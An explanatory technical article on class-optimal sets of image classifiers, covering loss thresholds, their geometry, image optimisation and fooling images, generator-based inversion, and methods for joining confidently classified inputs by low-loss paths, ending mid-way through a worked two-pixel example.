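# Class-optimal manifolds: the inputs that an image classifier assigns confidently to one class

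## The set of inputs that reach near-zero loss for a class

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "revolver". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through many steps of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs and stay fixed afterward. The class-optimal manifold of a class is the set of all pictures that the trained network assigns to that class with near-certainty.

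The inputs that reach near-zero loss for a class include much more than good photographs of it. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) worked with GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. The inputs it classified as golf balls with near certainty included a photograph of a golf ball, a photograph of a revolver with a computed pattern added, and a texture in which a person sees no object. The researchers coined the term "class-optimal manifold" and proposed interpreting networks by exploring this set piece by piece, finding members and joining them. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) added the formal definition in the version they published under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

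### From pixels to loss

A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. Classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, usually take 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. If the list has D numbers, the image is a point in a D-dimensional space, and moving along the straight line between two points cross-fades one image into the other. If every number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), the valid images fill a D-dimensional box, and almost all of them look like television static.

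For each of its C classes the network computes a score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. "Confidence" here means p_k(x), the probability that the network assigns to class k for the input x. It may differ from how often the network is right.

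The cross-entropy loss for class k is −log p_k(x), with the natural logarithm. It is zero when the probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, with k set to the correct label. Here the weights are fixed, k is any class we choose to study, and the input image varies.

Attackers also change images to lower the loss for a chosen class. They produce adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person would still give them the original label but the network gives them a different one. On CIFAR-10, attackers are commonly limited to changing each color value of a pixel by at most 8 out of 255. If an attacker pushes the loss for the wrong class close to zero, the resulting image belongs to that class's class-optimal set. Stopping as soon as the network's label changes usually leaves the loss too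 high for this.

### The definition and its thresholds

For a class k and a small threshold δ, Vrabel and colleagues define the set as

M(k, δ) = { x : −log p_k(x) ≤ δ }

which is the same as requiring p_k(x) ≥ exp(−δ). For small δ this is very nearly 1 − δ. The conversion is worth keeping at hand, because some researchers state thresholds as losses and others as probabilities.

| Loss for the class | Probability of the class | Where the value comes up |
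|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | upper end, roughly, for the photographs that Vrabel and colleagues chose as starting points on ImageNet |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | their usual δ |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | a looser δ that they used to follow a network through training |
| 0.051 | 0.95 | a common cut-off for "overconfident" |
| 0.693 | 0.5 | above this probability, no other class can score higher |
| 2.303 | 0.1 | an even guess among ten classes |
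| 6.908 | 0.001 | an even guess among 1,000 classes |

Vrabel and colleagues call a single member of the set a "mode" and first define it as an input that minimises the loss. Such an input may not exist, because softmax never returns a probability of exactly one from finite logits, so there may always be another input with a slightly lower loss. Membership in the set therefore depends on the loss threshold, whose value is a convention.

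Lowering the loss threshold δ gives a subset of the original set, since an input with loss below 0.0001 also has loss below 0.001. If δ is below 0.693, the set is also a subset of the decision region for class k, which contains all inputs for which class k has the highest score. The decision region can also contain inputs with much higher loss, especially when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, class k can have the highest score with a probability barely above 0.001, which gives a loss of almost 6.9. Two inputs in the same decision region can therefore differ greatly in confidence, and a result about the region may not hold for the class-optimal set.

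Two related terms come from *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023). A level set contains the inputs that the model assigns to a class with exactly a given confidence p, and a superlevel set contains those with confidence at least p. The class-optimal set is thus the superlevel set at p = exp(−δ). Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) had already studied such sets under the name "class manifold" in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, though mostly at a far looser threshold of 50%.

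### Why "manifold" is a loose word

In mathematics, a manifold of dimension m is a set that looks like ordinary m-dimensional space near each of its points. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The word tends to suggest a thin sheet or thread with a lot of empty space around it.

The class-optimal set has the full dimension D around any member whose loss is strictly below δ. The network's output varies continuously with the pixel values, so a small enough change in any direction keeps the loss below δ. A small D-dimensional ball around the member therefore lies entirely within the set.

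The same argument shows that a continuum of optimal inputs exists for a class, which Vrabel and colleagues call evident. One input with a loss strictly below the threshold is enough to guarantee it. This treats pixel values as continuous, although stored images have a finite number of brightness levels. Experiments are needed to find out how far the continuum extends and what else it contains.

Fixing the output exactly gives a thinner set. Requiring the confidence for class k to equal 0.999 imposes one equation on D unknowns, which leaves D − 1 degrees of freedom. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for regular level sets, those on which the gradient of the confidence never vanishes. At any point of such a set, the confidence changes with at least one pixel value, so the implicit function theorem lets us solve for that value in terms of the others, which remain free. The proof requires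 a continuously differentiable function, so it does not directly apply at the creases in many networks, where the slope jumps.

Fixing the whole list of C probabilities removes more dimensions. The probabilities must add up to one, so the list imposes C − 1 independent equations. The inputs that give one exact list generically form a set of dimension D − (C − 1), meaning that they do unless some of the equations happen to be redundant. That dimension is 3,072 − 9 = 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 − 999 = 149,529 for ImageNet at the usual image size. No input gives probability one for a single class and zero for the rest, because softmax cannot produce those values.

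The solid object also differs from two others that are called manifolds. The first is the manifold of natural images, the small part of the box that photographs occupy. Researchers commonly assume that it has far fewer than D dimensions, and it does not depend on any trained network. It overlaps with the class-optimal set, but neither contains the other. The class-optimal set can include textures that no camera would record, and it excludes photographs of the right object when the network is unsure of them. The second is the manifold of internal activations, the set of points that images of one class produce in a middle layer of the network. These points lie in a different space, with one coordinate per unit of the layer, and many different images can produce the same point.

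### A linear classifier, worked through

The simplest classifier shows most of the geometry. Suppose there are two classes, and the difference between their logits is s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant. Softmax then gives the first class the probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and its loss is log(1 + exp(−s)). Requiring the loss to be at most δ and solving for s gives

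w·x + b ≥ −log(exp(δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.001 the right-hand side is 6.91, so the class-optimal set is w·x + b > 6.91. This is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It lies inside the decision region, the larger half-space w·x + b > 0. The two boundaries are parallel, and the distance between them is 6.91 divided by the length of w.

Without a limit on pixel values, this set is unbounded. Moving deeper into it cuts the loss roughly tenfold for every 2.3 units of s, though the loss never quite reaches zero. The image can also change without limit along the D − 1 independent directions perpendicular to w (3,071 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image) while the loss stays exactly the same. So even this classifier gives near-certain labels to patterns that resemble nothing, and finding such patterns in a deep network is not by itself evidence of a property specific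 to deep networks.

When each pixel value is limited to between 0 and 1, the highest possible score is b plus the sum of the positive weights. If this maximum is below 6.91, the class-optimal set at δ = 0.001 is empty, even though the decision region may fill half of the allowed input space.

The definition also has a weakness, which is that the set depends on the overall scale of the logits, and this scale cannot be determined from the labels. In the example, dividing w and b by two leaves the decision region unchanged, but an input then needs an original score of 13.8 to count as a member. Comparing two networks at the same δ therefore partly compares their logit scales.

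With more than two classes, a linear classifier's set is still convex (a blend of two members is always a member), though it is no longer a half-space. It is convex because the loss is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is a convex function.

### Confidence far from the data

Many deep networks are piecewise linear. In a ReLU network, each unit passes positive numbers on unchanged (the unit is on) and replaces negative ones with zero (the unit is off). For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, with a row of coefficients and a constant for each class. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of polytopes, which are flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

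*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to show that the network's confidence in one class tends to one as an image x is scaled to αx for ever larger α. The points αx lie on a straight line that starts at the all-black image, zero, and passes through x. The line can cross only finitely many polytopes, and since each is convex, it cannot return to one it has left, so it eventually stays in a single polytope. There each class's logit changes at a constant rate. The lead of the class with the highest rate therefore grows linearly with α, and its softmax probability tends to one.

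The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical coefficients in any polytope, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The result then holds for almost every x; the exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly.

However small δ is, almost every ray from the origin eventually enters the class-optimal set of some class and stays there, so at least one class has an unbounded set. The theorem does not determine which class this is for a given ray, so it does not guarantee that every class has an unbounded set. Hein and colleagues also treat radial basis function networks, which do not show this effect. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the training images. Far from the data, every bump approaches zero, so the logits do too, and the probabilities become nearly equal. Sets with a small δ therefore stay within a bounded distance of the training images.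 The theorem does not cover vision transformers, the other main family of image networks, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input together.

Pixel values in valid images are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to them, as Hein and colleagues note. To test such images, they took uniform random noise images, multiplied each by the smallest factor that brought the network to 99.9% confidence, and then projected the result back into the valid range. They used small networks, and the median factors were 1.5 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 28.1 for house numbers (SVHN), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After the projection, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

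At a factor of 8.1, most of the noise values exceed the valid range and end up at full brightness, so the images are nearly white, with scattered darker specks. They are valid inputs but look unlike anything in the training data. However, 95% confidence corresponds to a loss of 0.051, about fifty times the usual δ, so the test does not show how many of them are class-optimal by that stricter threshold.

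In a second test, Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise and searched for the input each network classified most confidently, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The mean confidence rounded to 1.000 for all four networks, so at least half of the results for each network must have reached about 0.999.

Training can change this within the box. When Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence around noise, the mean confidence in the second test fell to between 0.013 and 0.162. The share of projected images above 95% confidence fell to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but was still 50.2% on SVHN. The theorem still applied outside the box, where scaling brought every network to 99.9% confidence, at a median factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST. For valid pictures, the extent of the set therefore depends on the network's training and has to be measured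 case by case.

### Convex, star-shaped and path-connected

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. It is star-shaped if it contains at least one point, called a centre, from which the straight line to every other point in the set stays inside. It is path-connected if a continuous path inside the set, not necessarily straight, joins any two of its points. A disc is convex, a five-pointed star is star-shaped but not convex, and a thin crescent is path-connected but not star-shaped. Every non-empty convex set is star-shaped, and every star-shaped set is path-connected because a path through the centre joins any two points.

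If a class-optimal set is convex, the network's confidence in the class stays near its maximum throughout every cross-fade between two images in the set. If the set is star-shaped, this holds for every cross-fade that starts from one particular image. If the set is only path-connected, a cross-fade may pass through images that the network classifies with less confidence or labels differently, but another continuous path between the same two images avoids them.

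A linear classifier's class-optimal set is convex, and it remains convex when restricted to the box. For a ReLU network, the same reasoning applies only within each polytope where the network is linear. Its class-optimal set is therefore a union of finitely many convex pieces, which need not touch.

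## Finding members of the set by optimising an image

To study a class-optimal set in a real network, researchers need images that belong to it. Some are photographs. Researchers find others by input optimisation, which changes an image's pixels step by step while keeping the network's weights fixed.

### The basic algorithm

1. Choose a class k, a threshold δ and a starting image, which may be random noise or a photograph.
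2. Run the network on the image and compute the loss L = −log p_k(x).
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the weight gradients in training, gives this too.
4. Move each pixel value a small step against the gradient, x ← x − η∇L, where η is the step size, and bring any value that has left the valid range back into it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until L is at most δ, or give up after a fixed number of steps.

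Differentiating the softmax formula shows what a step does to the logits:

∇L = −(1 − p_k)∇z_k + Σ_{j≠k} p_j∇z_j

Moving against this gradient raises the logit of class k and lowers each of the other logits in proportion to that class's current probability. Both terms shrink as p_k approaches one. At a probability of 0.999 the factor on ∇z_k is only 0.001, so plain gradient steps become very short where the set begins. Many researchers therefore use Adam, which rescales the step for each pixel value according to the size of its recent gradients.

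Vrabel and colleagues used Adam to alter their photograph of a revolver so that GoogLeNet classified it as "golf ball". They ran 1,024 steps with a step size of 0.005 and added two penalties to the loss. One was 0.1 times the mean squared difference from the original photograph, which kept the revolver visible. The other was a very small penalty on differences between adjacent pixels.

In another experiment, they searched in an untrained ResNet18, a smaller classifier. Searches that started from weak noise reached losses below 0.0005 within 4,096 steps. A similar search in an untrained GoogLeNet did not converge, and they attribute this failure to its much larger input. A failed search does not prove that the set is empty, since the optimiser may not have reached it.

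### Why searches end at different members

The effect of the starting image is clearest in a two-class linear classifier. The gradient always points along the weight vector w, so the search leaves the part of the image perpendicular to w unchanged, unless pixel values hit the limits of the valid range. Two different starting images therefore almost always lead to different members of the set. In a deep network the gradient changes direction during the search, but the search still stops soon after it enters the set, and the result often resembles the starting image.

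Instead of lowering the loss, a researcher can raise the logit z_k. This method follows ∇z_k alone and ignores the other classes, so a high logit does not guarantee that the image belongs to the set. If two classes both have a logit of 20, neither can have a probability above one half. Conversely, a logit of 5 is enough in a 1,000-class network if all the other logits are −10, because the loss is then about 0.0003.

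Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that raising a class's logit gave better-looking images than raising its probability. The usual explanation is that the optimisation can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits, without adding much evidence for the chosen class. They also consider the possibility that the softmax function makes the optimisation harder, but do not determine which explanation is correct.

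Adding a penalty R(x) with weight λ also changes which image the search finds. The search then minimises L(x) + λR(x), and it may settle at an image that has a low penalty but a loss L(x) still above δ. Such an image is outside the class-optimal set, however good it looks, so its loss has to be checked separately.

### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network would classify with high confidence, and had hoped the results would be recognisable. One network was LeNet, trained on the MNIST digits, which had an error rate of 0.94%. The other was a version of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, whose top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

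Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's output, not its gradients. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. At each iteration, it picks one stored image, alters it at random and runs the network on the result. The altered image then replaces the stored image for every class in which the network gives it higher confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues ran this with two image encodings. In the direct encoding, every pixel value mutates independently, which produces static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, using functions such as sines and Gaussians, and evolution alters that small network. The resulting images tend to contain symmetry and repetition. People had used this encoding to breed many recognisable pictures on the website Picbreeder by repeatedly selecting the images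 they liked.

| Network and encoding | Generations | Median confidence | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, direct | 200 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |
| LeNet, indirect | 200 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |
| AlexNet, direct | 20,000 | 21.59% | 1.53 |
| AlexNet, indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% | 0.127 |

None of the digit images looked like handwriting. At a δ of 0.001, the typical LeNet image belongs to the class-optimal set and the typical AlexNet image does not, though some indirectly encoded images reached 99.99% confidence on AlexNet. The direct encoding reached at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, and even 99% corresponds to a loss of 0.01, ten times the usual δ.

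Gradient ascent did better. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient of the class probability until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from both kinds of evolved image. Adding a regulariser made them more recognisable but slightly lowered the confidence.

Many of the indirectly encoded images contain some feature of the class, which a person can often pick out once told the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many images repeat one feature, and in many cases removing some copies lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on local features more than on the overall structure of an object. Separate runs also produced different patterns for the same class,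 so several kinds of feature can lead the network to assign that class.

The images were partly specific to the network they were evolved for. Nguyen and colleagues compared two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random initial weights. On average, 64.4% of the images evolved for one network got the same top label from the other, but only 6.1% had a confidence of at least 99% in both.

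They also tried to remove such images from the set by adding the evolved images to the training data as an extra class, training a new network and evolving images against it. For LeNet, 15 rounds of this made no difference, and evolved images still reached 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained AlexNet also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images to the new class. It had learned to detect the style of the encoding, so the drop in confidence does not show that other kinds of unrecognisable image had become rarer.

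AlexNet dates from 2012, but *SPOOF* (2025) repeats both evolutionary searches on modern convolutional networks and transformers and still finds high-confidence fooling images. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 was the most susceptible, reaching near-certain misclassifications after far fewer queries than the convolutional networks. The paper also introduces a simpler search that alters few pixels. Retraining on fooling images gave only partial resistance to this search, which still succeeded with slightly more queries.

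### What each constraint does to the image

An unconstrained search tends to produce high-frequency noise. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they suspect strided convolutions and pooling, the layers that reduce resolution inside a network. Backpropagation through these layers creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and each optimisation step adds some of it to the image.

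They describe several ways to suppress this noise. Most of their pictures maximise the activation of a group of units inside GoogLeNet, not a class probability, so the pictures show how constraints affect an optimised image but are not themselves evidence about class-optimal sets.

Total variation is a smoothness penalty that increases with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect, because it weakens fine detail more than coarse shapes. Both also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter reduces this side effect by blurring within regions while preserving the boundaries between them.

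**Random transformations.** Before each step, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image, so the search minimises the average loss over many altered copies. The loss is never negative, so if the average is at most δ, no more than a tenth of the copies can have a loss above 10δ. This excludes patterns that give a low loss only at one exact alignment with the network's pixel grid. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps of Adam.

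A **Fourier parametrisation** represents an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The program stores one number c for each wave instead of pixel values, and multiplies c by a scale s to get the wave's strength. In natural photographs, strength falls roughly as one over frequency, so the program makes s fall with frequency in the same way. By the chain rule, the gradient for c contains a factor s, and converting the step back into pixels multiplies by s again. Under plain gradient descent, a wave of ten times the frequency therefore changes a hundred times more slowly for the same pixel gradient. With Adam, which evens out the step sizes, the factor is closer to ten. Olah and colleagues also remove the correlations between colour channels.

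This rescaling changes which minimum of the loss the search reaches from a given start. Unlike a penalty, it keeps every image reachable and does not move the minima. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether a much longer search in pixel space would end at the same images.

A **diversity term** penalises resemblance between images that the program optimises together. Olah and colleagues measure resemblance by recording which features in a layer occur together in each image and comparing these records between images. For one unit that responds to balls, this produced several types of ball, where an ordinary search had produced one. The penalty can also introduce features unrelated to the target, such as stray eyes.

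**Learned priors.** The strongest constraint limits the search to images that a second model, trained on real images, can generate or assigns a high probability to. The results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which features come from the classifier and which from the second model. *VITAL* (2025) gets a similar constraint directly from reference photographs. It adjusts the image until the distribution of activations in each earlier layer matches the distribution for those photographs. This adds information about real images that the target unit alone may not contain.

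### Two golf balls from noise

Vrabel and colleagues used such constraints to obtain two very different members of the set for one class. They started from Gaussian noise and optimised it towards the class "golf ball" in GoogLeNet. By varying the regularisers and the random transformations, they produced one image that partly resembles a golf ball and another that contains only high-frequency patterns. Both have almost zero cross-entropy loss. They chose the second image because it had no obvious meaning, and later joined the two by a path of low loss.

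They maximised half the dot product between the activations and the target, multiplied by the square root of their cosine similarity. They chose this over minimising the cross-entropy, which produced images less suited to human perception, for reasons they call unclear. The dot product grows when the activations become stronger in the target direction, while the cosine similarity grows only when they point more exactly in that direction. When the activations are the logits and the target is class k, the dot product is z_k and the cosine is z_k divided by the length of the logit vector. Driving the other logits far below zero would reduce the cross-entropy but also lower the cosine, so this objective removes part of the incentive to suppress rival classes.

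The pair shows that one class-optimal set in GoogLeNet contains both kinds of image, but not how common either kind is, because the researchers chose the two images for their contrast.

### Training a generator to produce members

Optimising one image at a time is slow. An alternative is to train a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images that the fixed classifier assigns to a requested class. Once trained, the generator makes a new image from each new set of random numbers without further optimisation.

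Suhail and Sethi developed this method in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (2024) for small convolutional classifiers of digits, clothing, house numbers and the CIFAR-10 classes. A generator trained only to obtain the right label produced nearly the same image every time, a failure called mode collapse. They therefore supplied the label indirectly. The generator receives a random list of probabilities, one per class, and the largest entry marks the requested class. It also receives a grid in which one row and one column mark the same class.

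Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, give the fuller version, in which the training loss has four terms:

- cross-entropy, which rewards the requested label;
- Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the classifier's output probabilities are from the list the generator received;
- the average cosine similarity between the classifier's features for different images in a batch, which penalises images that resemble one another;
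- a penalty that pushes those features towards being orthogonal, again for variety.

The generators reached an "inversion accuracy" of over 95%, meaning that the classifier gave the requested label to more than 95% of their images. Those images are in the decision region, but not necessarily in the class-optimal set. The divergence term even pushes images away from that set, because it rewards outputs that match a spread-out list of probabilities.

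Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, replaced that list with one containing 1 for the requested class and 0 for every other class. The divergence then reduces to −log p_k(x), the loss that defines the class-optimal set. On all four datasets, the classifier assigns near-perfect confidence to their example images, which look unlike the training data. They report confidences for these examples but not what share of the generator's output falls below a given loss.

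Adding constraints can make the generator produce quite different images. To recover pictures similar to the training data, Suhail and colleagues also required that small changes to an image not alter its label or confidence, and that the loss have a small gradient with respect to the classifier's weights. They added penalties for rough textures and invalid pixel values. The resulting images resembled the training classes, though less so for classifiers trained on more data.

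The same researchers retrained classifiers on generated images, adding new ones to a "garbage" class after each round of training, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done with evolved images. In one test, a retrained digit classifier put most pictures of clothing in the garbage class. It assigned the few it misclassified lower confidence than any genuine digit. This test was easier than the one in *SPOOF*, because the pictures of clothing came from an existing dataset and nobody had optimised them against the retrained network.

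### Recognisable images from adversarially trained networks

Training the classifier adversarially can also make the results recognisable, even when the search has no smoothness penalty or learned prior. Adversarial training alters each training image, within a small distance of the original, to raise the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The network learns to keep its output stable under small changes to the image.

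Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, in this way. For ImageNet, they allowed changes up to a straight-line distance of 3 in pixel space. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, which range from 0 to 1, a change of that size alters each value by about 0.008, or 2 brightness levels out of 255. They explain the effect on image synthesis by saying that a network trained like this cannot rely on features that such small changes could erase, so a search that raises the class score has to add larger features that people can see.

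To generate an image, they drew a starting picture from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training images of the class, then took 60 gradient steps to lower the loss. For their version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, they kept the image within a distance of 40 from the starting picture, which allows an average change of about 0.1 per pixel value. The resulting images are recognisable and varied, partly because the starting pictures already have the typical colours and layout of the class.

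The method beats BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on one standard measure of image quality but does much worse on another. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and the labels are varied. On ImageNet, the method scored 259, BigGAN 233 and real photographs 332. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. The method scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples. Such images often mislead other networks too, including the one that computes the Inception Score.

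The ImageNet classifier used to make these pictures was only 45% accurate, so a network can be used to make recognisable images without being a good classifier. A network can also associate a class with recognisable features that don't belong to it. When the researchers trained a network to tell horses from zebras, using a different limit on the changes, it appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and turning zebras into horses did not work as expected.

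By contrast, *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) summarises earlier findings that the same search in an ordinary network produces imperceptible and meaningless changes. Santurkar and colleagues took a fixed number of steps rather than stopping at a loss threshold, so their images may not all be class-optimal for the network that produced them.

### Recognisable images without adversarial training

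Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable images from ordinary networks by changing only the search. They write the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

Here P_r is a small image of r by r pixels, "resize" enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the result in the valid range. The search adjusts all layers at once. The single-pixel layer affects the whole picture, so its gradient is the sum of contributions from every location. These produce a large step if they share a sign, but cancel if the sign alternates, as in a fine pattern. Broad shapes and colours therefore develop faster than fine noise, as they do under the Fourier parametrisation.

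In these experiments, Fort and Whitaker optimised an image to match a text description rather than a class. They used CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and the search raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the description. The search took 100 steps, each averaged over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and added noise. It used three CLIP networks together, although one was enough.

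Fort and Whitaker removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Optimising the pixels directly produced the familiar noise. Adding the random changes and the three networks gave the image some structure, but only the full method gave coherent pictures. They report that the random changes and the multi-resolution layers each failed without the other. The power spectrum of the generated images also fell as one over the square of frequency, as it does in natural images.

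The quality still varied between runs and descriptions, and some CLIP networks worked badly for no obvious reason. The researchers gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight to keep the requested words from appearing as text in the picture. They have no complete theory of why the layers prevent noise. The experiments do not directly produce members of a class-optimal set, because a high similarity to a caption is not the same as a low loss for a class.

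Fort and Whitaker obtained both noise and coherent scenes from the same networks, so the noise in their case came from the search. This weakens the common inference that a network has learned nothing resembling an object if an ordinary search returns only noise.

### Why the results are not a random sample

In the two-class linear classifier, every search that starts outside the set moves straight towards the boundary and stops within one step of crossing it. These searches therefore return only images with losses just below δ, even though the set extends far beyond the boundary. In a deep network, too, the chance of finding a particular member depends on how many starting images lead to it under the chosen objective and constraints, so it may not match the share of the set occupied by similar images.

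When Suhail and colleagues plotted the classifier's features for the images their generators produced, each class formed two separate clusters. Increasing the weight of the cosine-similarity term produced more clusters per class, with the classifier unchanged. The number of clusters therefore depended on the search settings, so the two clusters don't show that the classifier recognises each class in two ways.

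A search can prove that a certain kind of member exists by finding one example with a loss below δ, but it cannot prove that a kind is absent. Counting the results of many searches also does not estimate how common each kind is, because that requires sampling the input space without favouring low loss.

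## Joining two members by a path of low loss

Input optimisation returns single images, each a point in the class-optimal set. To find out whether two points lie in the same connected piece of the set, researchers look for a continuous path of images between them along which the loss stays low.

### From weights to pixels

The idea comes from research on training neural networks. A network's weights also form a long list of numbers, so every trained network is a point in a "weight space". Training from different random starting weights ends at different points, and researchers used to picture these points as separated by regions of high loss. In 2018, teams led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler found simple bent or curved paths that join such points at low loss, so every point on the path is a working network. Researchers call this mode connectivity. A straight path is enough only in special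 cases.

Vrabel and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied the image instead, so a path gradually turns one image into another.

The simplest path is a straight line, which cross-fades one image into the other. The loss often rises somewhere along this line, and this rise is called a loss barrier. A path of low loss then has to bend around the barrier.

### Projecting midpoints back into the region

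Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) had already described a way to find bent paths in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. Their paths only have to keep the same label, however low the confidence. For two images x₁ and x₂ with the same label, the procedure is:

1. Compute the midpoint m = (x₁ + x₂)/2.
2. If the network gives m a different label, find the smallest change r that restores the original label, and replace m with m + r.
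3. Sample points on the straight lines from x₁ to m and from m to x₂. If they all have the right label, accept the path.
4. Otherwise, apply the whole procedure to x₁ and m, then to m and x₂, and join the two results.

The procedure has no rule for stopping when it fails to find a path of low loss. If two images lay in separate pieces of the region, it would keep subdividing the path forever.

Fawzi and colleagues tested it on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier similar to AlexNet, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. One image was always a validation photograph, which was not used in training. The other was a second photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else that an attack had altered so that the classifier assigned it to the class, or random noise altered in the same way. They found a path for every pair, and the paths were close to straight.

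However, these paths generally leave the class-optimal set. The smallest change that restores a label moves the midpoint only just across the decision boundary. At the boundary, two classes tie for the highest score, so the loss is at least about 0.69, hundreds of times the usual δ of 0.001. Fawzi and colleagues also defined the regions over all real pixel values, so a path may include images that no screen could display.

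*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) keeps the basic idea and describes these paths as its closest predecessor. It corrects wrongly labelled points with a method modelled on DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

### Optimising the worst point

Vrabel and colleagues also bend the path, but they start from the point with the highest loss and lower its loss as far as they can:

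1. Choose two images A and C with near-zero loss for the class.
2. Compute the loss at evenly spaced points on the straight line from A to C.
3. Call the point with the highest loss B.
4. Starting from B, lower the loss by gradient steps, moving only perpendicular to the line AC. Call the result B′.
5. Compute the loss along the straight lines from A to B′ and from B′ to C.
6. If the loss on either segment exceeds δ, apply steps 2 to 5 to that segment.

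To keep a step v perpendicular to AC, the program can subtract the component of v along AC. If u is the unit vector from A to C, the corrected step is v − (v·u)u. At B the loss peaks along the line, so its slope in that direction is zero and the gradient is already perpendicular. In later steps, the correction prevents the image from sliding back towards A or C, which would leave the barrier in place.

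For their main experiment, Vrabel and colleagues used GoogLeNet and ImageNet validation photographs with losses of about 0.0001 or less. They computed the loss at 1,000 points on the straight line, then optimised B for 1,024 steps of Adam with a step size of 0.005. They added the same two penalties as for the revolver and set the weight of the smoothness penalty by trial and error for each class. They then checked the new path at 500 points. An ordinary PC with a small graphics card was enough for these experiments.

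### One path in numbers

An image with only two pixel values, x and y, can illustrate the algorithm. Suppose there are two classes, pixel values have no limits, and the chosen class's logit exceeds the other's by s = 2x² + 4y + 2. As with the linear classifier, a member at δ = 0.001 must have s ≥ 6.91.

| Point | Position (x, y) | Lead s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | 10 | 0.00005 |
| C | (2, 0) | 10 | 0.00005 |
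| B, the worst point between A and C | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.127 |
| B′, after optimising B | (0, 1.5) | 8 | 0.0003 |
| D, the worst point between A and B′ | (−0.75, 0.94) | 6.875 | 0.00103 |
| D′, after optimising D | (−1.05, 1.34) | 9.56 | 0.00007 |

A and C are both in the set, but the class probability falls to 88% halfway between them. The line AC runs along the x-axis, so the optimisation can change only y. Raising y to 1.5 brings the loss at B′ well below δ.

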